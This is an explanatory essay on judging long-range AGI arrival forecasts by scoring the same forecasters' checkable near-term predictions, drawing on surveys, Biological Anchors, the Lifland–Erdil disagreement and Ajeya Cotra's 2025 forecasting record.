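# Judging unresolved AGI forecasts by the same forecasters' near-term predictions

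## Why AGI dates are judged by shorter-range predictions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Researchers, company heads, professional forecasters and survey panels have published estimates of when such a system will arrive, and these differ by decades. Nobody can check the estimates yet, so people deciding which to believe look at how well the same forecasters predicted nearer events in AI, such as a benchmark score or a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad.

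Two forecasts from 2026 show how wide the disagreement is. The later one comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters. The median expert put AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster (a generalist with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) put it in 2047. Both years are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which both groups gave an 80% chance.

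The early date comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They call this Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) and define it as better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

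Some of the gap is due to timing. The panel answered in April and May, while the AI Futures Project wrote just after METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that AI progress at the company Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate. That estimate led people to forecast much earlier dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi quotes Eli Lifland as saying that his median for a "superhuman AI researcher", a narrower milestone than TED-AI, had moved from about 2030 to 2027. But 2030 was already far from 2050, so six months of news explains only a small part of the difference.

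### What an AGI date consists of

An AGI date consists of a definition of AGI and a year, or preferably a probability distribution over years, for its arrival. Two people who name different years may only be using different definitions, so the definition has to come first.

The LEAP survey question was about a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. (A footnote to the same write-up gives a different threshold, better than top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.) TED-AI requires at least as much skill as the system in the survey question. The survey adds a price limit and a commercial release, which could delay its date somewhat, but it would be odd if they delayed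 it by twenty years, so the two groups do disagree about the future.

Other definitions differ more. Several large surveys of AI researchers have asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by a careers-advice organisation, gives 2047 as the median from the 2023 survey. The LEAP superforecasters' year is also 2047, but this is a coincidence, because the survey asked different people a different question three years earlier. The researchers' answers also depended heavily on wording. When the survey asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, they gave only a 20% chance by 2079, although it is hard to describe an occupation as anything but a bundle of tasks.

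The forecasting platform Metaculus defines AGI by four conditions, one of which requires general robotic capabilities, and its forecasters' median date was 2033 as of February 2026. 80,000 Hours objects that this definition is too strict, because robotics lags behind the rest of the field, and also too lax, because a system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs. METR points to definitions that replace capabilities with economic effects, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, uses the term to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), he has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can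 derive general relativity, a test that an AI able to handle nearly all office work could fail.

The second part of an AGI date is the probability distribution. A careful forecaster will put some probability on next year, some on 2040 and some on never. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived. It doesn't show the spread, so the better surveys also collect quartiles. The LEAP experts' quartiles were 2039 and 2065.

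Because those years assume that AGI comes before 2100, they look earlier than the experts' overall view. If F(t) is the chance of AGI by year t on that assumption, the overall chance is 0.8 × F(t):

| Year | Chance by then, if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance passes 50% in the late 2050s, though this is a rough estimate because it multiplies medians that may come from different panellists. The overall chance also shows the disagreement more fairly than the two headline years do. The panel's experts put about 20% on AGI by 2039, while the AI Futures Project put 35–65% on something similar by the end of 2027.

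A median is also different from a mode, the single most likely year. AGI distributions usually have a long right tail, because arrival can slip by decades but cannot come earlier than today, and this makes the median later than the mode. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a month-by-month story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and many readers took that year for the authors' median. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later.

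Many public forecasts give no probability distribution. Hassabis said "two to three years" in October 2026 without a probability. His estimate has also moved quickly, from five to ten years away in December 2025 to around 2030 in May 2026 and 2028 or 2029 in October, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Anyone comparing such statements has to fill in the missing probabilities. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* acknowledges some guesswork in converting forecasters' various ranges into 80% intervals.

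### When a forecast resolves

Resolving a forecast means settling it as true, false or a number, under rules fixed in advance. The rules must specify what counts, by what date, and who or what decides.

AGI forecasts are often too vague to grade. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of nine predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the prediction doesn't define AGI, so it is unclear how anyone could grade it a year later. The report is otherwise unusually disciplined. It grades its own predictions every year, and when a prediction has several conditions, it counts all of them, not just the easiest.

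Some questions get around the difficulty by letting people decide whether AGI exists. The LEAP question resolves when more than half of the panellists agree that it does. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted threats to humanity in 2022, included a question that depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists. Rules like these guarantee an answer, but they require forecasters to predict people's opinions as well as the technology.

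Good rules for resolving a question do not shorten the wait for its outcome. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, three years after the tournament, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The next batch will not resolve until 2030.

Waiting for the AGI dates to resolve is a slow way to choose between them, and it also doesn't expose both sides to the same risk of looking wrong. Suppose TED-AI has not appeared by the end of 2027. A forecaster who gave it a 50% chance of appearing by then loses only a little credibility, because the forecast gave the same chance to its not appearing. If governments or companies deliberately slow AI development in the meantime, the forecast may not resolve at all, because Lifland and his co-authors assumed no substantial slowdown. A forecaster with a median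 of 2050 faces no comparable deadline for many years, and until then only an early arrival could count heavily against that date.

### The yardsticks for nearer predictions

A near-term prediction is a dated claim about AI that someone can check within about five years. Most of the useful ones refer to a few tests.

MATH is a set of high-school mathematics competition problems with final answers that a program can check. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. FrontierMath is a much harder set of original problems, some at research level, that mathematicians wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for the world's best secondary-school students. Forecasters have predicted when an AI system would reach its gold-medal standard.

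SWE-bench Verified tests AI systems on 500 real software issues from open-source projects, which they have to fix so that each project's own tests pass. METR's time horizon, by contrast, has no maximum score. METR measures how long various tasks, mostly in software, take a skilled human, and then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds 50% of the time, or 80% for the stricter version. A two-hour horizon at 80% means that the system completes about four in five of the tasks that take a skilled human two hours.

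Forecasters care about the coding measures because progress may speed up if AI systems can do the work of building better AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* treats performance on hard coding tasks as an indicator of that possibility. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, call the time horizon flawed but still the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. Naam disputes this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing far shorter tasks in real work than the time-horizon chart implies.

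The panel that gave 2050 and 2047 also made a prediction on one of these yardsticks in the same survey. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how long the 80% time horizon, then 1.5 hours, would be by the end of 2026. The median expert answered 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, and a new model reached 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. This prediction can be checked within months, while the same people's AGI dates may take decades to check.

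The AI Futures Project has also made a near-term prediction that can be checked. Less than three months before its November update, even the most aggressive version of its model gave a probability of under 4% that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November. Lifland and colleagues now infer a factor of 1.7 from METR's estimate. This prediction is harder to grade than the panel's because METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and could only guess how much of it was due to AI.

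### Trusting the dates of those who did well

The proposal is to score forecasters' near-term predictions and then give more weight to the AGI dates of those who did well.

Judging forecasters by their near-term predictions is appealing partly because credentials do not settle whose AGI forecasts to trust. 80,000 Hours reviews five groups of forecasters and finds a weakness in each. Company leaders see the next generation of systems before anyone else, but they have money to raise and products to promote. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis has acknowledged that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. Academic researchers have less to sell, but expertise in one type of algorithm does not make them good at judging trends across the whole field. Many skilled generalist forecasters know little about AI.

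The idea of settling such disputes by scoring forecasts is older than the current argument about AI. Harford, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*, describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts disagreed radically about the course of the Cold War. Tetlock collected checkable political and economic forecasts from a wide range of experts and waited to see which came true. His later work on unusually accurate forecasters introduced the word "superforecaster".

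People already apply the method to AGI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scores superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself on their predictions of measures such as FrontierMath, the METR time horizon and AI revenue, and asks whose forecasts look best overall. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, says it follows the AGI forecasters it thinks have the best track records. It adds that most of the famous names in AI make no specific predictions, so they have no record to score.

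Judging AGI forecasts this way works only if accuracy about near-term events predicts accuracy about the AGI date. There is a decent case that it does to some extent, since people who understand what drives AI progress, or who change their minds promptly when the evidence changes, should do better on both kinds of question.

One argument against this method is that benchmark forecasts and AGI dates depend on different judgments. A benchmark forecast mostly tests a view about how fast measured capability is rising, while an AGI date also depends on how much further capability has to rise to meet the definition. Two people can agree on every benchmark score for the next three years and still be twenty years apart on AGI, because one thinks the benchmarks capture most of what matters and the other thinks they leave out the hard part. Scoring their benchmark forecasts would not show whose AGI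 date is more likely to be right.

The two kinds of forecast also cover very different time ranges. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites evidence of superforecasters' skill at predicting events up to 300 days ahead, and 80,000 Hours warns that skill at forecasting near-term current events may not carry over to distant and radically novel ones. The Forecasting Research Institute describes using short-term skill to assess long-term judgment as an ideal, but its first test found no clear link between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk. Whether skill carries over therefore needs to be tested rather than assumed just because the alternative is to wait until 2050.

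Judging an AGI date this way starts with choosing near-term predictions that bear on it, since a correct prediction about chip prices may have little to do with AGI. The evaluator then collects everything the forecaster predicted on those subjects, including the misses, and scores it against a simple rule such as "the trend continues", because a forecaster who cannot beat that rule has shown no special insight. Comparing forecasters makes sense only after this scoring. The last step is to test whether near-term accuracy carries over to longer-range forecasts, and how far to move the AGI date depends on the result.

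## Choosing predictions that bear on an AGI date

An AGI date depends on how fast measured AI capability is rising and how much further it must rise to count as AGI. Most near-term predictions test only a forecaster's judgment of the speed, so it is easy to trust their judgment of the remaining distance because they were right about the speed.

### An equation for the time left

Suppose that capability rises at a steady pace r and still has a distance D to go. The time left, T, is D divided by r. In logarithms:

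log T = log D − log r

Logarithms suit the problem because people's uncertainty about such quantities is usually multiplicative, as in "it could be twice as far". If someone's uncertainty about the distance D is independent of their uncertainty about the pace r, the variance of log T is the sum of the variances of log D and log r.

How much a forecaster can learn by watching the pace depends on which of the two they were unsure about. The table shows this for two invented forecasters, each with a median of ten years. Each range has about a two-in-three chance of containing the true figure, and the last column applies if the pace turns out exactly as the forecaster expected.

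| Forecaster | SD of log D | SD of log r | Variance removed by learning r | Range before | Range after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsure mainly about distance | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.09 of 0.73, or 12% | 4.3–23.5 years | 4.5–22.3 years |
| Unsure mainly about pace | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.64 of 0.73, or 88% | 4.3–23.5 years | 7.4–13.5 years |

Both forecasters start with the same spread of dates. Learning the exact pace leaves one almost as unsure of the date as before but removes most of the other's uncertainty.

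An unexpected pace of progress also changes the AGI date, but it scales everyone's estimate of the time remaining by the same factor. Two people who agree about pace but disagree about how much progress AGI requires might put it 5 and 20 years away. If progress is twice as fast as they expected, their estimates fall to 2.5 and 10 years, which are still a factor of four apart.

Real forecasts differ from this model. The pace may change, so last year's pace is an imperfect guide to the next decade's. More data can also leave a forecaster less certain. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of evidence would narrow its forecast for automated coding. It replied that the evidence probably would, but that signs of a later date could spread the probability over more years.

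Distance and pace also have to be in the same units. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues that most benchmark scores have no natural scale, so the slope of a chart depends on how much weight the test gives to each bit of progress. A rise from 80% to 90% may be a bigger or smaller step than a rise from 20% to 30%. METR's time horizon does have a natural unit, the time a skilled human needs to complete a task. But the AI Futures Project acknowledged in August 2026 that it is unclear what horizon an AI would need to automate coding, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

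### A forecast that failed on pace

The best-known forecast to use this structure openly is Biological Anchors, a 2020 report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. She measured the distance to AGI in computation. She used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AGI, then estimated how fast developers were gaining access to effective computation, meaning raw computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Her median forecast was in the 2050s.

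Scott Alexander now thinks that date is about twenty years too late. His Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the error to underestimating the growth of effective computation. Cotra's figures implied that it would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but later data from Epoch AI gave a factor of 10.7. The largest part of the gap came from algorithms, whose efficiency tripled each year, when Cotra had expected it to grow by a factor of about 1.3. She had relied mainly on one study of image classification, an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the available gains.

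Growth of 3.6 times a year is 0.56 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, and growth of 10.7 times a year is 1.03. Alexander describes the total growth needed as about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take almost 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one. The forecast from a related model by Tom Davidson moved by a similar amount, from 2043 to 2030, when reviewer John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into it.

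An error in the assumed pace of progress can therefore shift a forecast AGI date by a decade, and a near-term prediction can reveal that error. If Cotra had given a dated forecast of algorithmic efficiency, the problem would have been visible within a few years. She had warned that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that the hard part was always estimating how much computation AGI requires, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. She may have, but nobody can check her estimate until AGI exists. Alexander's defence of it is no firmer, because it rests partly on a subjective sense of how far AI is from the goal. Six years of data have settled a good deal about the pace in Cotra's model but very little about how much computation AGI requires.

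### Lifland and Erdil

Epoch AI explains why late AGI dates need not go with low benchmark forecasts in its write-up of a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Its examples are Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher who co-founded the company Mechanize. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how well they think benchmarks track progress towards AGI. Lifland's median for AGI was around 2031 when he posted about this. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) put full automation of remote work about 20 years away, or roughly 2045, with about a 30% chance that it would come within ten years.

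Lifland's argument starts from RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making code run faster on a chip. He estimated when AI would reach the top of the benchmark, then listed the gaps between such an AI and one that could make AI research go five times as fast. The AI would still have to handle longer projects, weaker feedback and larger codebases, and do so more cheaply or quickly than people. He thought AI could plausibly close these gaps within a few years. He called this the most important part of the argument and said he was very unsure of it. He also conceded that the data came nowhere near refuting someone who expected closing the gaps to take a long time.

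The benchmark part of that argument has been accurate so far. RE-Bench scores a human expert's solution as 1, and the best AI score rose from about 0.6 at the end of 2024 to 1.13 a year later, close to the survey's median forecast of 1.1. But Epoch AI notes that the tasks are unusually clean, with good feedback and little parallel work, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code. The result therefore barely reduces the uncertainty about the length of Lifland's gaps.

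Erdil rejects the starting point. "Which trend do we extrapolate?" he asks, since no benchmark measures the ability to automate remote work. A trend in labour's share of the American economy would put automation a century or more away. He thinks revenue is the most reliable guide, and this requires an estimate of how much revenue full automation would bring in:

- Workers receive about 60% of American GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages. That makes about $7.4 trillion a year.
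- The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the worldwide figure would be about $30 trillion. Erdil lowers it to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs.
- If the revenue of the chipmaker NVIDIA kept growing at its average exponential rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years.

He expects growth to slow well before then, as it did for internet companies after 2000, and this is how eight years becomes twenty.

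Lifland and Erdil therefore disagree about how fast AI will progress as well as how much progress AGI still requires. Lifland expects AI to speed up AI research. Erdil gave only about a 10% chance that, at some point within a decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times faster for several months without a large increase in computing power. He thinks experiments need computing power and real-world data that extra AI researchers cannot replace. Predictions about research automation would test this disagreement, unlike predictions about exam-style benchmarks.

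In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Lifland's median for an Automated Coder had moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. His November date of 2027 is for a superhuman AI researcher. Lifland and colleagues define that milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

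Erdil gave his estimate of twenty years in April 2025, so comparing it with Lifland's newest date exaggerates their disagreement. Revenue, his preferred measure, has grown very quickly since then. Epoch AI calculates that the annualised revenue of the leading AI developers rose about 4.8 times during 2025, and Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, puts Anthropic's alone at $47 billion in May 2026. Erdil said he would be surprised if the industry's revenue doubled every year for eight years. One or two extraordinary years cannot refute that, but they should change his view more than any benchmark score would, because he chose revenue as the measure.

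In the April update, Kokotajlo and colleagues cut their estimate of the METR time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Unusually, the update also changed an estimate of distance. Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

A rough calculation separates the effects of the two changes. If the current 80% horizon is 1.5 hours, a working year is 2,000 hours and growth is plain exponential (the group's own model is more complicated), a three-year horizon is about 12 doublings away. Those doublings take 66 months at 5.5 months each and 48 months at 4 months each. Lowering the requirement to one year removes another 6 months. Readers can check the faster pace, which accounts for 18 months of the difference, against METR's later measurements. The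 lower requirement came from one person's impression of one model, and readers can't check it against any published score.

### More impressive or more useful

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has described the same split from his experience as a user. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) observes that models are becoming more impressive as fast as people who expect AGI soon predict, but more useful only as fast as people who expect it later predict. He wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that he had spent perhaps a hundred hours building small tools for editing transcripts and choosing clips, that the models were "5/10" at these simple language tasks, and that the experience had led him to expect AGI later.

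The survey results for 2025 partly fit Patel's contrast. The median respondent expected a best score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the actual best was 40.7%. Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory were less accurate, but the result Epoch AI found most striking counted against Patel's view. Respondents expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of the year, and it reached $30.4 billion. If revenue measures usefulness, AI was becoming useful faster than either camp had predicted.

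By contrast, Naam finds that between June and October 2026, the length of real task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Both findings can be true because customers will pay a great deal for a tool that speeds up part of a job, even if it cannot do the whole job, so revenue can grow rapidly while full automation remains far off.

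Patel's argument about usefulness included a claim about how far off AGI is, which events have partly tested. In autumn 2025 several guests on his podcast argued that AI would not do significant jobs until it became far more reliable, could learn continually from experience, or gained some other major improvement in design. Wiblin recounts that programmers began handing substantial projects to AI agents only two months later, although he could see no progress on continual learning or the other supposed obstacles. This is evidence against the view that coding agents needed those improvements, but it doesn't show that AGI doesn't need them. According to Tom's Guide, Demis Hassabis, who himself expects AGI early, still listed continual learning among the unsolved problems in an April 2026 interview.

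### Using one outcome for two purposes

When an AI system reaches a milestone early, the outcome is evidence about both AI progress and forecasters. Capability arrived sooner than expected, so AGI may too, and the forecasters who predicted the milestone look better than those who did not. Both conclusions are legitimate, but an observer who draws them carelessly counts one outcome twice.

Suppose Ann and Ben agree that AGI is 20 units of capability away. Ann expects 2 units of progress a year and puts AGI ten years off. Ben expects 1 unit a year and puts it twenty years off. Actual progress turns out to be 2 units a year. Ignoring the time that has passed, an observer who treats this as evidence about the world divides 20 by 2 and gets ten years, and one who treats it as evidence about the forecasters trusts Ann and gets the same answer.

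It is a mistake to start trusting Ann and then halve her forecast from ten years to five because progress has been twice as fast as Ben and many others expected. Ann already assumed the faster pace when she forecast ten years, so her date needs no correction.

To avoid this, the observer should first work out what date each forecaster ought to give after seeing the outcome, and then decide how much weight each deserves, using the probability each had given to what happened. Here Ann stays at ten years and Ben moves to ten once he accepts the new pace, so it no longer matters which of them to trust. If Ben had thought AGI was 40 units away, he would move from forty years to twenty, and Ann's success on pace would not be direct evidence of whose distance was right. It could still count in her favour if forecasters who judge pace well also tend to judge distance well, but that needs separate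 evidence.

The same mistake is possible with real forecasts. Inc. Russia reports that in November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% amid a run of AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics, not all of which had passed independent checks. Someone who adopts Legg's 65% should not raise it further because of the mathematics results, since it probably already reflects them.

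Todd compared forecasters over 18 months and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. If the leaders' errors are any guide to their AGI dates, those dates should move later. A reader might conclude from the comparison that AGI is closer than people thought and that the leaders deserve more trust, but it gives no reason to choose a date even earlier than theirs.

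### When a benchmark soared and a date slipped

FrontierMath and Metaculus provide a recent example of the pace of AI progress and the predicted AGI date diverging. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best AI score on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, but such a correction could not explain a rise of more than 90 points.

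Over most of the same period, from August 2025 to July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for "weakly general AI", a looser milestone than the platform's main definition of AGI, moved later. On 26 July, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed it at 23 August 2028. Astra's score came after that date, but models had been improving quickly all year.

Part of such a slip can come just from time passing. If forecasters think a milestone has a 20% chance of arriving in any given year, their median is about three years away. If a year passes and the milestone hasn't arrived, their median is still about three years away, so the calendar date has moved a year later even though they have learned nothing discouraging. A slip of less than eleven months between August 2025 and July 2026 would mean the expected wait had shortened.

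The forecasters may also have thought that research mathematics had little to do with the milestone, which would be a judgment about distance. In contrast, FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked forecasts by well-known researchers and found that everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 made it earlier. Someone who had predicted the near-perfect Tier 4 score in July 2025 would deserve a lot of credit, but nobody could have used that prediction to determine which group was right to move its date as it did.

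### Matching the prediction to the disagreement

The predictions that are easiest to grade tend to reveal the least about how far away AGI is. It is easy to check whether a model won an olympiad medal, but the result can depend on which problems the organisers set. Google and OpenAI both announced models that solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) compares the difficulty ratings that an American team coach gave the problems. The five solved problems were rated 25 or below, and Google's system had already solved a problem rated 30 in another competition. The remaining problem was rated 50. The medal showed that the models had become more reliable, but almost nothing in the contest could have revealed a new ability.

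Predictions about coding cover tasks that range from very clean to very messy. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* expects that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, if the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. The same post gives a little under 30% to full automation of AI research by the end of 2028. So a forecaster can predict very strong coding results and still think human researchers will probably be needed two years later.

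Wiblin gives reasons why even METR's chart may exaggerate how close AI is to doing a whole job. The people whose times METR uses as the human baseline are new to the software, and a colleague who knew it well might sometimes finish in a tenth of the time. METR's rule of thumb is that an AI that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length always solves about a third of them, sometimes solves another third, and never solves the rest, even with repeated attempts.

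Measures of complete, paid work come closer to testing how far AI is from AGI. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that complex benchmarks are a fundamentally flawed way to anticipate job automation, even when hundreds of experts help to make the tasks realistic. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cites findings that AI still fails at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. The same page also cites evidence from METR that models can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years, so a forecaster's prediction of when the failure rate will fall to 50% would be more informative than today's rate.

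Research automation bears most directly on the early dates, and it is the hardest to measure. The AI Futures Project now gives most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at leading companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is 2 today, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

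The group prefers this measure partly because it is less uncertain about the value AI must reach, but it is very uncertain about the present value. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as something like a lower bound, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives about 44 months. Forecasts of uplift can't be graded until there is an agreed way to measure uplift.

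The useful predictions are the ones on which people who expect AGI early disagree with people who expect it late, even if those predictions are harder to settle.

| Type of prediction | Assumption it tests | Do holders of early and late dates disagree about it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark score | Measured capability keeps rising at the expected pace on tasks with checkable answers | Somewhat. Survey respondents with early dates forecast higher FrontierMath scores, though both groups were about equally accurate on benchmarks overall |
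| Olympiad result | AI can solve difficult, self-contained problems reliably | Little. A gold medal is compatible with AGI in 2030 or 2050 |
| Autonomous coding | AI can work alone on long projects, and success on clean tasks carries over to messy ones | Less about clean tasks than about messy ones |
| Revenue | Capability turns into economic value, and growth continues as the industry gets larger | Yes, about how long rapid growth can last. Erdil expects it to slow |
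| Research automation | AI can speed up its own development, so the pace itself increases | Yes, strongly. The AI Futures Project builds its early dates on this, and Erdil doubts it |

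## Collecting a forecaster's dated predictions

Few forecasters publish a full record of their near-term predictions, so an evaluator usually has to assemble one from survey answers, blog posts, interviews and remarks on stage. The evaluator's choice of which predictions to include can change the verdict.

### Rules for admitting a prediction

Each entry in the record needs the prediction's date, the exact claim with its deadline, a probability or range, and a source that will settle the claim. The evaluator also has to look for every other prediction the forecaster made on the same subject.

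A prediction's relevant date is the last day the forecaster could take new information into account, which can be well before publication. For example, Wiblin interviewed Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Biological Anchors report, on 20 October 2025 but released the recording months later. Anyone who dates her remarks by the release will fault her for ignoring models that did not exist when she spoke.

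Anyone collecting forecasts should convert relative deadlines to calendar years as soon as they record them. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* complained that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said something like AGI was two to three years away, and was still saying so 20 months later. If that is accurate, the record should keep both predictions, each with its own deadline.

The exact wording matters more as the expected date gets closer. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, notes that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. Scott Alexander's entry in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* is a good example of exact wording. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He wrote this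 after someone misinterpreted his views.

Forecasters often don't give a range, even when invited to. The 2025 survey that Epoch AI wrote up let people add 80% intervals, but only 149 of the 380 who forecast the RE-Bench score gave a valid one. Without an interval, an evaluator can't tell whether a large error surprised the forecaster.

It also matters who resolves the questions. Eli Lifland resolved that survey's questions and chose the scoring method, so he kept his own entry anonymous on the leaderboard, as he explains in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

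The hardest rule to follow is completeness. Someone who answers twenty yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin will get about ten right, and can be made to look brilliant or hopeless depending on which ten people repeat. Old posts, even embarrassing ones, are valuable because they show what was left out. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* argued that trends did not justify expecting AGI before 2030. The sceptic who wrote it left the post up and added in 2026: "It looks like I was wrong!" AGI has not arrived, so this is a change of mind and not yet a failed prediction, but an evaluator can find it only because the post is still there.

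### Cotra's predictions for 2025

Cotra is a good test of these rules because she registers numerical predictions and then publishes her own account of the errors. On 13 December 2024 she answered the 2025 survey, which had five questions about benchmarks, four about the risk ratings OpenAI gives its models, one about AI companies' revenue and one about public concern.

She says she was too optimistic about nearly every benchmark and much too pessimistic about revenue. She still came third out of just over 400 entrants, because the ranking was relative and the others also made large errors. She forecast about $17 billion of annualised revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined, far below the actual figure of about $30.5 billion but slightly closer than the median entrant's forecast.

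FrontierMath was the one benchmark she wasn't optimistic about, and the date of her entry matters a great deal there. About a week after she answered, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best reported score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24% and the best score on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to about 72%. People who entered the survey after the announcement knew about these results when they answered.

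Results for three members of the AI Futures Project show how much this can change a ranking:

| Forecaster | Rank among all 413 | Rank among those with similar information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jonas Vollmer | 10th | 8th of 275 who forecast after o3 |
| Thomas Larsen | 16th | 14th of 275 who forecast after o3 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 41st | 8th of 138 who forecast before o3 |

Forty people finished ahead of Kokotajlo, and 33 of them had seen o3's results. Cotra finished third without having seen those results, so at most two of the 138 early entrants beat her.

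Some later entrants, however, seem to have overreacted to new information. Epoch AI found that the median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% too low before o3 and about 10% too high afterwards. Cotra's excess optimism about the other benchmarks looks more like a general tendency to expect fast benchmark progress, since it can't have come from overreacting to o3. An evaluator should take that tendency into account when reading her AGI date.

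The revenue error depends on a disputed starting point. The survey told entrants that the three companies' annualised revenue stood at $4.7 billion, but this relied on a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. Epoch AI later put the total for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Cotra thinks she reached her answer by multiplying the supplied figure by a growth rate, which gives three ways to judge it:

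- Taken as written, $17 billion was too low by a factor of 1.8.
- It implied growth of about 3.6 times. The same growth from $6.4 billion gives $23 billion, too low by a factor of 1.3.
- Cotra at first thought she had misread the question as asking for the whole year's revenue, which turned out to be very close to $17 billion. On that reading she was almost exactly right.

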